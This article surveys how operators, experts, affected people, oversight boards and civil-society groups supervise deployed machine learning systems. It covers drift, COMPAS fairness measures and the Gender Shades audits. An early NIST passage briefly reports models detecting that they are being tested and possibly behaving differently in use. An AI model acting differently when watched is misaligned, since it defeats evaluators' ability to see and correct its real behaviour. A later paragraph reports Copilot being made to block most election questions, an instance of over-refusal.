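# Independent oversight boards and civil society organisations as supervisors of machine learning systems in use

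## Who supervises a machine learning system after launch

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour developers obtain by fitting a model to examples instead of writing every rule by hand. Companies and public bodies use such systems to rank job applicants, screen benefit claims, read medical scans, match faces and fill social media feeds. A system counts as deployed once its outputs affect real people. Its maintenance phase then begins, and for as long as the system runs, someone has to monitor it, correct it, retrain it on newer data or take it out of use. Most of that work falls to the operator, the company or public body that runs the system and can change it or switch it off. Doctors, benefit claimants, review panels and advocacy groups also examine deployed systems, without taking orders from the operator. Evidence is scattered on how much harm they find and how often the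 operator then acts on it.

### From training to maintenance

Developers usually decide what the system should predict or produce, then collect data, clean it, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Then they test the model on examples they held back from training and connect it to the service where it will run. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) lists seven such phases, ending with monitoring the deployed model for declining performance. *SoK* (2021), an overview of machine learning governance, also counts retirement as a step. It notes that the test before launch relies on the assumption that the held-back examples come from the same distribution as the training data, which means roughly the same mix of people and circumstances. A good test score therefore indicates how the model would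 perform if the world stayed as it was when the developers collected the data.

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at the US standards agency NIST drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They argue that controlled tests before launch cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in use. The paper mainly concerns generative AI, such as chatbots, but Rao, Keller and colleagues consider its concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning.

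### Why behaviour can worsen

Suppose a city council trains a model on five years of housing benefit claims to pick out claims an inspector should check for errors. It works well for the first year, but then its flags get worse for three reasons, even though nobody has changed the model. First, many claimants take up app-based delivery work, and the model starts flagging honest people because their income changes every week, a pattern that is rare in the old data. Second, the council opens the benefit to students, whom the training data barely covered. Third, the software supplier updates the component that reads scanned payslips, and the new version misreads one large employer's format.

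A fourth reason is that the model's decisions can skew the data used to retrain it. Suppose 5% of claims contain errors in both the north and the south of the city, but the model assigns 80 of every 100 inspections to the north. Inspectors will find about four errors in the north and one in the south. If the council retrains the model on the number of errors found in each district, the north will appear to have four times as many errors, and next year's inspections will be concentrated there again.

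The delivery workers' case is an example of drift, a change in the data or in the world that makes a trained model less accurate or less fair over time. Sometimes only the inputs change, as when more claims show irregular income. The operator can detect this by comparing this month's claims with the training data. In other cases, the link between the input and the right answer changes. Irregular income used to go with mistakes on the form, and now it goes with delivery work. This kind of change is harder to detect because the operator needs the true answers for recent cases, which engineers call ground truth. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that these answers are often late, costly or unavailable. In the invented council, a claim that no inspector opens never gets a true answer.

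*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) measures how quickly models for predicting suicide risk get worse by comparing older models with models trained in the same year as the test data. It uses the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who has the outcome above a randomly chosen person who does not. A model trained in the ordinary way on pooled data lost on average 5.14% of its AUC over two years and 12.1% over eight. The paper's own method, designed to withstand drift, lost 2.57% and 7.65%. Another method lost only 5.16% over eight years, but its worst AUC when freshly trained was 0.721, compared with 0.833 for the paper's method. A steady score can therefore come from a model that was never good. An average loss also doesn't show which patients are affected, and that matters to anyone looking for unequal treatment.

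### The operator's own checks

Operators supervise their systems after launch, at least in principle. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers of human oversight. In real-time oversight, a person checks individual outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, developers study performance across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, someone enforces rules and contracts; the paper gives the example of a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining.

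A case reviewer is a person the operator employs to check or override individual outputs. In the council, that is the inspector who opens a flagged file. She can clear an honest delivery rider, but the model will still flag the next one. The monitoring team looks at totals and can have the model changed, but may never meet a rider. The inspector and the monitoring team both work for the council. Case reviewers have drawn much criticism. Ben Green, for example, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that even effective reviewers would make unjust systems look legitimate.

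An outside supervisor is a person or body that examines a deployed system but does not take direction from its operator. Demand for outside supervisors comes partly from distrust of internal monitoring. One participant in the NIST workshops asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?"

### Four kinds of outside supervisor

Subject matter experts, such as doctors, social workers and forensic scientists, know the field in which the system is used. They can compare an output with the case in front of them, and sometimes with what happened to the patient or client later. They may recognise errors that look plausible to a software engineer. They usually don't see the full set of outputs unless they obtain records and study them. As professionals, they can refuse to follow a recommendation, publish a study or testify in court, but they cannot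 change the software. A university or a research grant may pay them, but very often their employer is the hospital or agency that operates the system. Gaube and colleagues count domain experts among the staff whom an organisation assigns to oversight, and a senior radiologist in that role is part of the operator's own checks. She counts as an outside supervisor when she studies another hospital's system independently.

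Affected groups are the people a system makes decisions about or for, whether or not they use it themselves. They know the consequences first-hand, such as unpaid rent or a closed bank account. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data handling by EU institutions, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that they may not know software was involved. Rao and colleagues add, from earlier research, that people stay silent when reporting is too burdensome or when they don't know they can report. Some harms are also spread so thinly over thousands of people that no single person could recognise them. Affected people can complain, appeal, go to the press or, where the law allows, sue, but they are not paid for this work.

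An oversight board is a standing panel, formally separate from the operator's management, that reviews a system or its decisions. It can often learn more than other outsiders because the operator or a statute may let it obtain documents and question staff, but its access is limited to what they grant. Boards' powers range from giving advice to making binding decisions. Their funding normally comes from the operator or from the public authority that set up the board. An internal committee may also do useful work, but it is part of the operator. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020) recommends that companies form internal oversight committees, drawn from their own employees where these have the knowledge, to examine algorithms for unfairness.

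Civil society organisations are non-profit bodies independent of government and business, such as advocacy groups, legal charities and research groups. They mostly see what a system shows the public. To learn more, they collect people's reports, ask users to pass on what a platform showed them (data donation), and use legal rights to information. AlgorithmWatch was among the first organisations to use the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to request internal data from Google on whether the AI Overviews in its search results draw traffic away from other websites. In October 2025 it joined the Mozilla Foundation and others in what AlgorithmWatch's *Reality check and a special present* (2025) calls a "mass request" for daily lists of the most viral posts in each EU country. Making a request does not guarantee receiving the data. These organisations cannot order an operator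 to do anything, so they work through publicity, lawsuits and lobbying, and through regulators, which can give such orders. Foundations, governments and private donors fund them.

### AlgorithmWatch and the Algorithmic Justice League

Lorena Jaume-Palasí, Lorenz Matzat, Matthias Spielkamp and Katharina Anna Zweig founded AlgorithmWatch as an initiative. Its *Transparency & Governance reporting* dates the present non-profit company to 2017 and lists 26 staff, including interns, in June 2026. It works from Berlin and Zurich. Its *financial statement as at 31.12.2025* (2026) records income of about €2.01 million, about 96% from grants and under 2% from donations. For a study of chatbots during three German state elections, researchers used 817 prompts and collected 598,717 answers, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Annual Report 2024* (2026). The organisation also pays journalists stipends of €7,200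 to investigate algorithms. Since May 2025 it has invited people to report discrimination through an online form, and in *Algorithmic discrimination* (2025) it promises to investigate these reports. In 2026 AlgorithmWatch has published work on AI-generated sexual images on X, face recognition against demonstrators in Georgia, and the EU's plans to loosen its AI rules. It has also investigated Microsoft's influence on EU policy about data centres, and in November it was campaigning on child protection online. A fair part of this work is lobbying on legislation or energy use, so only some of the €2 million is spent on examining deployed systems.

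Joy Buolamwini launched the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) in 2016 after finding, as a graduate student at MIT, that facial analysis software struggled to detect her face but not those of her lighter-skinned peers. She finished her project wearing a white mask. With Timnit Gebru, she measured gender and skin-type bias in commercial facial analysis products, including IBM's and Microsoft's. AJL combines research with art, including spoken-word video. It is legally a fiscally sponsored project of another non-profit, Code for Science & Society. It names the Ford and MacArthur foundations and individual donors as supporters, and the Rockefeller Foundation lists it as a grantee for a project to help hackers and ordinary people expose algorithmic harms. *Comply To Fly?*, by Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, draws on scorecards from hundreds of travellers at 91 US airports about the face scans at security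 checkpoints. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA’s Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) reports that 99% received no spoken notice that they could opt out. The travellers had answered a campaign's appeal, so the figure describes only them, not air passengers in general. The Institute's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini Concludes Global ‘Coded Bias’ World Tour* (2026) records that in March 2026 Buolamwini finished a year-long tour of six continents for the fifth anniversary of the documentary *Coded Bias*.

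### Four questions about independence

Nearly every body that examines algorithms calls itself independent. Independence depends on at least four things: who appoints the members, who pays, who sets the agenda, and who controls publication. A body can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

No operator appoints the leadership of AlgorithmWatch, for example. Spielkamp, the executive director, holds half the shares in the company, Christina Elmer and Angela Müller hold a quarter each, and the three members of the supervisory board are unpaid. Its financial independence is less clear. Three foundations (Alfred Landecker, Mercator and Schöpflin) and the German federal ministry for education and family affairs each gave more than a tenth of the 2025 budget. AlgorithmWatch's *Vision, Mission & Values* commits it to accept only funding that leaves it free to address issues "freely,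 thoroughly and objectively". Readers have to take this commitment partly on trust, although AlgorithmWatch's campaign against federal surveillance plans is some evidence for it. AlgorithmWatch controls its own publications, but funders can still steer a non-profit by paying for work on one topic and not another. An operator that neither appoints its leadership nor funds it can also influence what it studies by restricting access, which makes a system harder to test. X, for instance, blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into sexualised images.

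Restrictions on publication can hinder outside review, as happened with the British exam grades of 2020. The regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm but, according to the EDPS, was met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual did have an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Even a fully independent panel can lack that authority.

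### Detection, correction and withdrawal

Detection means someone has shown, with evidence others can check, that a deployed system's outputs harm people through error, unequal treatment, breach of rights or unsafe content. Correction means the operator changes the system, or the way staff use it, and the harm decreases. Withdrawal means the operator stops using the system for the task in which it caused harm.

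In the invented city, a legal charity detects a problem by gathering the files of 60 delivery riders and showing that the model flags them far more often than other claimants whose forms are just as accurate. The council apologises and pays the 60 what it owes them, which helps those riders but does not change the model. If the council retrains the model and a repeat of the charity's comparison shows the gap closing, it has corrected the system. It might also scrap the model. But councils drop software for many reasons, such as an expired contract, and may buy a similar product the following year, so a withdrawal after a critical report is weak evidence that the report caused it.

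AlgorithmWatch found that Microsoft's chatbot Copilot gave false answers about the German state elections. On 28 August 2024, Microsoft then changed Copilot to block over 80% of the group's questions about candidates, rather than making its answers accurate. Copilot had previously answered most of those questions.

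## Why outsiders might notice what operators miss

An operator has the code, the logs and the staff, so it is not obvious why anyone outside should notice harm that the operator misses. The argument that they might goes roughly like this:

1. Case reviewers overlook many errors.
2. The operator's monitoring of totals doesn't make up for that, because the operator chooses what to count and may have little reason to look for some harms.
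3. Outsiders know things, or care about things, that the operator doesn't.
4. They can gather enough cases to tell a pattern from bad luck.
5. They can explain, by a standard that others accept, why the pattern counts as harm.

The claim about case reviewers has the most evidence, and the claim that outsiders can gather enough cases has the least, at least when they lack the operator's data.

### Can case reviewers do the job?

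For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green collected 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made by a machine alone, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

Green argues that reviewers mostly cannot do what these documents expect. People tend to defer to automated advice, even after training and explicit instructions to verify it. When they do depart from the advice, they usually do so in the wrong cases. Police officers in London who worked with live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores, but commonly to detain people the algorithm would have released. Several studies also found them harsher towards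 Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Explanations of the algorithm's reasoning haven't helped much, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

Operators may miss an algorithm's mistakes partly because catching them is hard. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to judge when its predictions are wrong, which can be harder than making the predictions.

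Not all the evidence supports this. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a risk score helps child welfare staff decide which families to investigate, an evaluation found that staff overrode many of the erroneous scores. Green acknowledges this and thinks some designs help, such as asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that researchers still dispute how strong these biases are and thinks no general verdict on human overseers is available.

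Green's evidence dates from 2021 or earlier. Gaube and colleagues cite newer work that mostly agrees with it, including a 2024 hiring experiment in which explanations did not offset the damage from incorrect AI advice, and a 2025 study of doctors who may lose skill at colonoscopy after working with AI. If so, that is also a problem for outside supervision, because the outside expert may have trained in a hospital that uses the same software. Reviewers seem to miss many errors, but the evidence doesn't show that they can't do the job at all.

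### How a reviewer can protect a bad system

Green's other objection is that human review makes bad systems look legitimate. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consult COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The court required a list of known concerns to accompany the score and relied on judges' discretion in using it. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green finds this circular, because a score has no purpose if judges may use it only when they would have passed the same sentence anyway, since it has to change some sentences to improve sentencing.

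Operators can also blame a system's errors on the person who reviews its output. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation rather than the technology, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives should have checked further, but they hadn't chosen the software.

If managers can answer every criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, they have less reason to monitor how the system performs across thousands of cases. Green documents this excuse but doesn't measure whether agencies with reviewers monitor their systems less than agencies without them.

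Lawmakers still rely on the remedy he criticised. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, read the EU's AI Act as relying on human overseers to counteract unfair outputs. They find that the Act doesn't provide for oversight at the level of the organisation or say how long oversight must last.

### Moving oversight to institutions

Green proposes that institutions oversee algorithms instead. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify it in writing, with evidence that staff can oversee it. Researchers would test whether staff can do so in experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without their approval. One of his models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's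 approval for surveillance technology.

Green's proposal gives outsiders a say over whether a system should exist, but nearly all of their involvement comes before launch. After that, it leaves most supervision to the agency, which is asked to keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. So if the model goes wrong two years after the vote, the people looking for problems work for the agency that argued for buying it.

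Laux is more cautious about whether institutions could do better than the case reviewers. He separates people who shape a decision as it happens from people who review it afterwards, such as auditors and appeal bodies, and argues that both groups can lack competence or have bad incentives. For example, an auditor who hopes for another contract may go easy on the company, and an untrained reviewer settling a disagreement between an official and an algorithm may side with the algorithm. Laux also sees a difficulty in Green's written justifications. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, but people disagree about what a fair outcome is, and an official report can make that question look settled.

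Laux suggests six principles for oversight bodies, drawn from political theory and the way democracies limit the power of officials. They include fixed terms, collective decisions and openness to challenge in court. Some of them conflict. For example, rotating auditors makes them harder to capture but also removes people just as they have learned how a system works. Laux does not report a trial of an oversight body that follows these principles.

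Green's criticism of reviewers can also apply to institutions, since a council vote or an audit can make a weak system look respectable. An institution improves on the case reviewer only if it can find faults that the reviewer can't and somebody has to act on them.

### What outsiders know

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, gives a reason for outside supervision that would hold even if every reviewer were excellent. A pilot who supervises an autopilot pursues a goal that everyone on board shares, but the software in a fleet of driverless cars divides risk between passengers, who pay for the cars, and pedestrians, who don't. Engineering skill doesn't settle how to divide it. Rahwan's "society-in-the-loop" therefore adds a social contract to the human in the loop: society agrees on which values to trade off, who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. Someone then has to check that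 the system complies. Rahwan notes that in ordinary government people express such expectations through elections, opinion polls, civil society and the media.

An operator can easily overlook harm to people outside a transaction, which economists call a negative externality. With the housing benefit model in the invented city, for example, the council's accounts record the money that inspectors recover, but not the rent payment that a delivery rider missed while an inspector checked an honest claim. The rider knows about the missed payment, and a tenants' advice centre may know too.

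People who know about a harm may still be unable to demonstrate it. Rahwan observes that lawyers and ethicists are good at recognising violations but can't always state them in terms an engineer can test, while engineers can't always describe a system's behaviour in terms a lawyer can judge. His own contribution was an online survey about dilemmas for driverless cars, which had collected more than 30 million decisions. The survey records respondents' preferences but can't be used to check whether any car on the road complies with them.

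Gaube and colleagues give outsiders a smaller part in their three-layer framework. They define oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to assign and train particular people. By this definition, a rider who complains is not an overseer, though her complaint may be a useful signal to one. They say successful monitoring depends on whether overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, overseers also need the authority and skill to act, and a feasible action to take.

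Outsiders seem to meet only some of these criteria. The rider has information that the council lacks, and a charity's statistician may interpret it well, but neither has the authority to act on it.

One of the framework's worked cases shows the advantage insiders have. An imagined employer uses software that transcribes video interviews and scores the applicants. The software is less accurate at transcribing people whose first language isn't English, which can lower their scores. A hiring manager sees the transcription error rate for one applicant at a time, but a technician can compare scores across groups of applicants. The employer can therefore find the problem without outside help if someone decides to make that comparison.

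Gaube and colleagues describe ways in which internal oversight can fail. They mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. When they filled in their template for the hiring case, they also found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. They completed the templates themselves, for four fields of use, and nobody measured whether harm fell. The framework helps to locate gaps in an operator's supervision, but it does not show that outsiders fill them.

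### Harms that show only in the totals

Suppose the council's model wrongly flags 15% of honest delivery riders but 10% of other honest claimants, and that riders make up 5% of honest claimants. In a month with 2,000 honest claimants, 100 are riders, and the model wrongly flags 15 of them instead of the 10 it would flag without the disparity. It also wrongly flags 190 other claimants. If five inspectors share the work equally, each opens about 41 honest people's files, of which three belong to riders instead of two. Hardly anyone would notice the extra file. The inspectors also see only flagged claims, so they don't know how many riders weren't flagged and can't work out the rate.

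To find the disparity, someone has to compare enough people for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Statisticians commonly set two conditions. If there is no real difference, the test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time (the significance level). If the difference is real, the test should detect it 80% of the time (the power). For two groups of equal size with wrong-flag rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

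n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The term in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. With rates of 10% and 15%, that term is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175 and the squared difference is 0.0025, which gives about 683 honest people per group. Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples this number because the difference is squared.

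Riders are only 5% of honest claimants, so a random sample would need about 13,700 people (683 ÷ 0.05) to include 683 riders. But fewer riders would be enough, because a sample that size would also include about 13,000 other claimants and estimate their rate very precisely. A calculation that allows for the unequal group sizes gives about 415 riders in a total sample of 8,300. Someone who can identify riders in advance needs only 683 people from each group, or 1,366 in all.

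But all these people need to know the correct answers, and the council usually has them only for flagged claims. It would also have to send inspectors to a random sample of unflagged claims, which would cost money and annoy people who have done nothing wrong.

An outside group would find such differences harder to detect. A charity with reliable files on 60 honest riders and 60 other honest claimants would have only about a 13% chance of detecting a difference between wrong-flag rates of 10% and 15%. To have an 80% chance with so few files, the rates would have to be about 10% and 30%. The charity's clients are also probably not a random sample, since people seek help when something has gone wrong, so their files will make the wrong-flag rate look higher than it is. Anyone who compares twenty groups at the 5% level should also expect about one false alarm, even if the model treats them all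 alike.

Some harms are visible only in totals, which is mainly a reason to give outsiders access to data. The operator has the totals, so it is better placed to find these harms unless it doesn't want to look. Without access, outsiders can expect to detect large disparities but miss moderate ones.

### How many people have to complain

Complaints come from people who have experienced the harm, and collecting them requires no sample or inspectors. If the model harms 200 people and each has an independent 1% chance of complaining, the probability that nobody complains is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The council therefore has about an 87% chance of receiving at least one complaint.

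One complaint looks like an isolated mistake, though. If the complaints office opens an investigation only after five similar cases, the calculation changes. The expected number of complaints is two. The formula for exactly k complaints is:

P(k) = C(200, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 200. The probabilities of zero to four complaints add up to about 95%, leaving about a 5% chance of five or more. The office will probably hear about the problem but never investigate it.

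Those odds improve if more people report harm or if complaints are pooled. If a campaign raises the reporting probability from 1% to 5%, the chance of at least five complaints rises to about 97%. Now suppose the probability stays at 1%, but ten cities use the same software and it harms 200 people in each. Each city would receive two complaints on average, while an organisation that receives all of them would average 20 and almost certainly get more than five. Pooling is one of the better reasons to think that an outside group could notice something each operator misses, even if the group is no cleverer or more virtuous than the operators.

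The 1% is an assumption, and only real complaint records can replace it. People also don't report independently of one another. A newspaper story can prompt dozens of complaints in a week, while a community that distrusts the council may send none. Complaints also don't show how many people the system affected. Twenty complaints from riders are a reason to draw the sample, but they don't show that riders fare worse than others, because riders may be better organised.

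### Harm by whose standard? The COMPAS dispute

Even with good data, two parties can disagree about whether the same results show harm. The best-known case concerns COMPAS, the score that the Wisconsin court allowed. In 2016 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They found wrong matches in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a score of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk.

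For the people with two years of records, ProPublica's counts give these results:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share rated higher risk among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share rated low risk among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended among those rated higher risk (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

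ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating meant much the same for both groups, since about 60% of the people who received one in each group went on to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) names the rival standards. Error rate balance, which ProPublica used, requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. Predictive parity, which Northpointe used, requires an equal positive predictive value. Other critics of ProPublica preferred calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. COMPAS roughly met predictive parity and calibration but failed error rate balance.

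The disagreement is about which denominator to use. COMPAS gave a higher-risk rating to 805 black defendants who did not reoffend. They were 45% of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, and 37% of the 2,174 whom COMPAS rated higher risk. The 349 white defendants in the same position were 23% of those who did not reoffend and 41% of those rated higher risk. Black defendants therefore fared worse by the first measure and white defendants by the second. The two measures are easy to confuse. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica itself wrote that COMPAS had misclassified 45% of black "higher risk defendants", when the 45% referred to black defendants who did not reoffend.

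Northpointe could not have satisfied both standards by writing better code alone. Take a group in which a share p reoffends. Multiplying p by (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate, gives the share of the group that the tool flags correctly. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the share who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate, FPR. Chouldechova writes the result as:

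FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a tool had a PPV of 61% and an FNR of 37% for everyone, close to the overall COMPAS figures. With base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, it would wrongly flag 42% of the black defendants who didn't reoffend and 26% of the white ones. A developer could equalise the false positive rates and keep PPV equal, but only by making the tool catch a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

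Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who reoffend, and equal average scores across groups for those who don't. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of those cases. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it applies to human judges too.

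ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* described this research as a far-reaching critique of such formulas. An operator could equally take it as a defence, since nobody can build a tool that passes every test. Neither reading settles what a court should do, because the theorem rules out only one combination of properties. A court can still choose among the others or decide not to use a score at all.

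The purpose of the score matters a good deal here. Chouldechova shows that when a high score leads to a stricter penalty, unequal error rates can mean harsher average treatment for one group's members, even among those who don't reoffend. That supports ProPublica's standard of equal error rates for decisions about bail, but the argument is weaker where a high score brings extra help. Calibration also has a practical use because without it, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a judge would have a reason to read the same score differently for black and white defendants.

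*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified a mistake in how ProPublica had built its two-year dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still stands. It did affect the predictive values, and the base rates that Chouldechova took from the same data are probably too high as well, though her equation holds whatever the base rates are.

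All these figures count arrests, so they miss people who commit crimes without being caught. If police arrest black residents more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups may still be wrong about their behaviour. More court records of the same kind would not resolve this uncertainty.

An outsider who reports a disparity therefore has to defend the choice of measure as well as the count. The law may offer little help. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines fairness so broadly that Northpointe and ProPublica could both have cited it to defend their measures. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the Act mentions fairness five times in 144 pages and defines it only in the preamble, as a mixture of inclusion, equal access, gender equality, cultural diversity and the absence of discriminatory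 effects.

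## Tests from outside the system

An outside test is an audit that uses only what the public can see of a system, without code or internal data. ProPublica needed a public records law to examine COMPAS, but outsiders can test many other systems without one, because anyone who can send a system an input can record the output. In the best-known case, three companies cut their error rates within months of such a test, though the test may not have been the reason.

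### How an outside test works

The tester starts with a question she can answer by counting, such as whether a product misjudges women's faces more often than men's. She chooses inputs, records the outputs and labels each one right or wrong. Then she compares the error rates for groups of inputs that differ in the trait she is studying. How she gets the outputs depends on the system.

The simplest way to test a system from outside is to send it chosen inputs. Many companies sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs submit requests and receive results. A tester who opens an account sees what any paying software developer sees. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the tester has to ask each question several times.

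A social media feed depends on who is looking, so testers cannot choose a single input for it. Instead, they create simulated accounts, often called sock puppets. They give each account an age and some interests, and a program scrolls through its feed. If two accounts differ only in their stated age and their feeds keep differing, age is probably the reason. However, a simple rule such as liking every make-up video only crudely imitates a teenager's behaviour.

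Scraping means copying web pages automatically, for instance every job advertisement on a site each morning. It collects a lot of material cheaply, but it captures only what the site shows the scraper, and many platforms forbid it. In data donation, volunteers often install a browser add-on that records their feeds. Those feeds reflect years of real behaviour, which simulated accounts lack, but volunteers aren't a random sample of users, and the tester doesn't control what they click.

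Outsiders can publish what they find, whichever method they use. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that companies rarely share the results of internal audits.

None of these methods would reveal much about the housing benefit model in the invented city. The public can't query it, and the letters a claimant receives don't show whether it flagged her. A charity that submitted made-up claims to see which ones the model flagged would be committing fraud. Outside tests therefore tend to cover products that anyone can buy or sign up for, which aren't necessarily the systems that do the most harm.

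### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three products that guess whether the face in a photo is male or female, one each from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. Existing photo collections were poorly suited to testing them. In one that the US government had designed to be geographically diverse, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, so a product could have misjudged every one of them and still scored over 95%.

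So Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from the official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because many women sit in their parliaments. A dermatologist settled each person's place on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types from light to dark. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The researchers labelled people as women or men by name, title and appearance, since the products offered only those two answers. They ran the test in April and May 2017 and found these shares of misclassified faces:

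| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The last column doesn't show most of the problem. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the collection but at least 61% of each product's errors. Separate figures for sex and for skin type would also have missed some of it, because Face++ was nearly perfect on darker-skinned men. For women with the darkest skin, type VI, two of the products did little better than chance, with error rates of 46.5% and 46.8%, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*.

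Chance is very unlikely to explain these gaps. The collection included about 270 darker women and 385 lighter men. About 30 people in each group would have been enough to detect even Microsoft's gap, the smallest of the three, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for the delivery riders.

A better objection concerns photo quality, because almost all the darker faces came from African parliaments, and the European photos tended to be sharper, with less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison using only the 437 South Africans, whose photos were consistent and whose skin types varied most. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and none of the other South Africans. This result largely answers the objection, although only 91 of the South Africans had lighter skin.

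The test could not show what caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or styles of appearance that were rare in the training photos, and that skin colour itself may not be responsible. They couldn't check this because none of the companies had described its training data.

### The companies named and the companies not named

The researchers sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017, with the product names removed, and published the names the following February. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a repeat of the test in August 2018, which added Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company. The Algorithmic Justice League lists this follow-up among its research. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each product's error rates for the groups it handled worst and best.

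| | Named in 2018 | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | No test | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | No test | 31.4 |

IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. Their overall error rates also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so the companies did not improve results for darker-skinned women by making them worse for everyone else. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors at once in the first study mattered, because each then had a reason not to be the last to improve.

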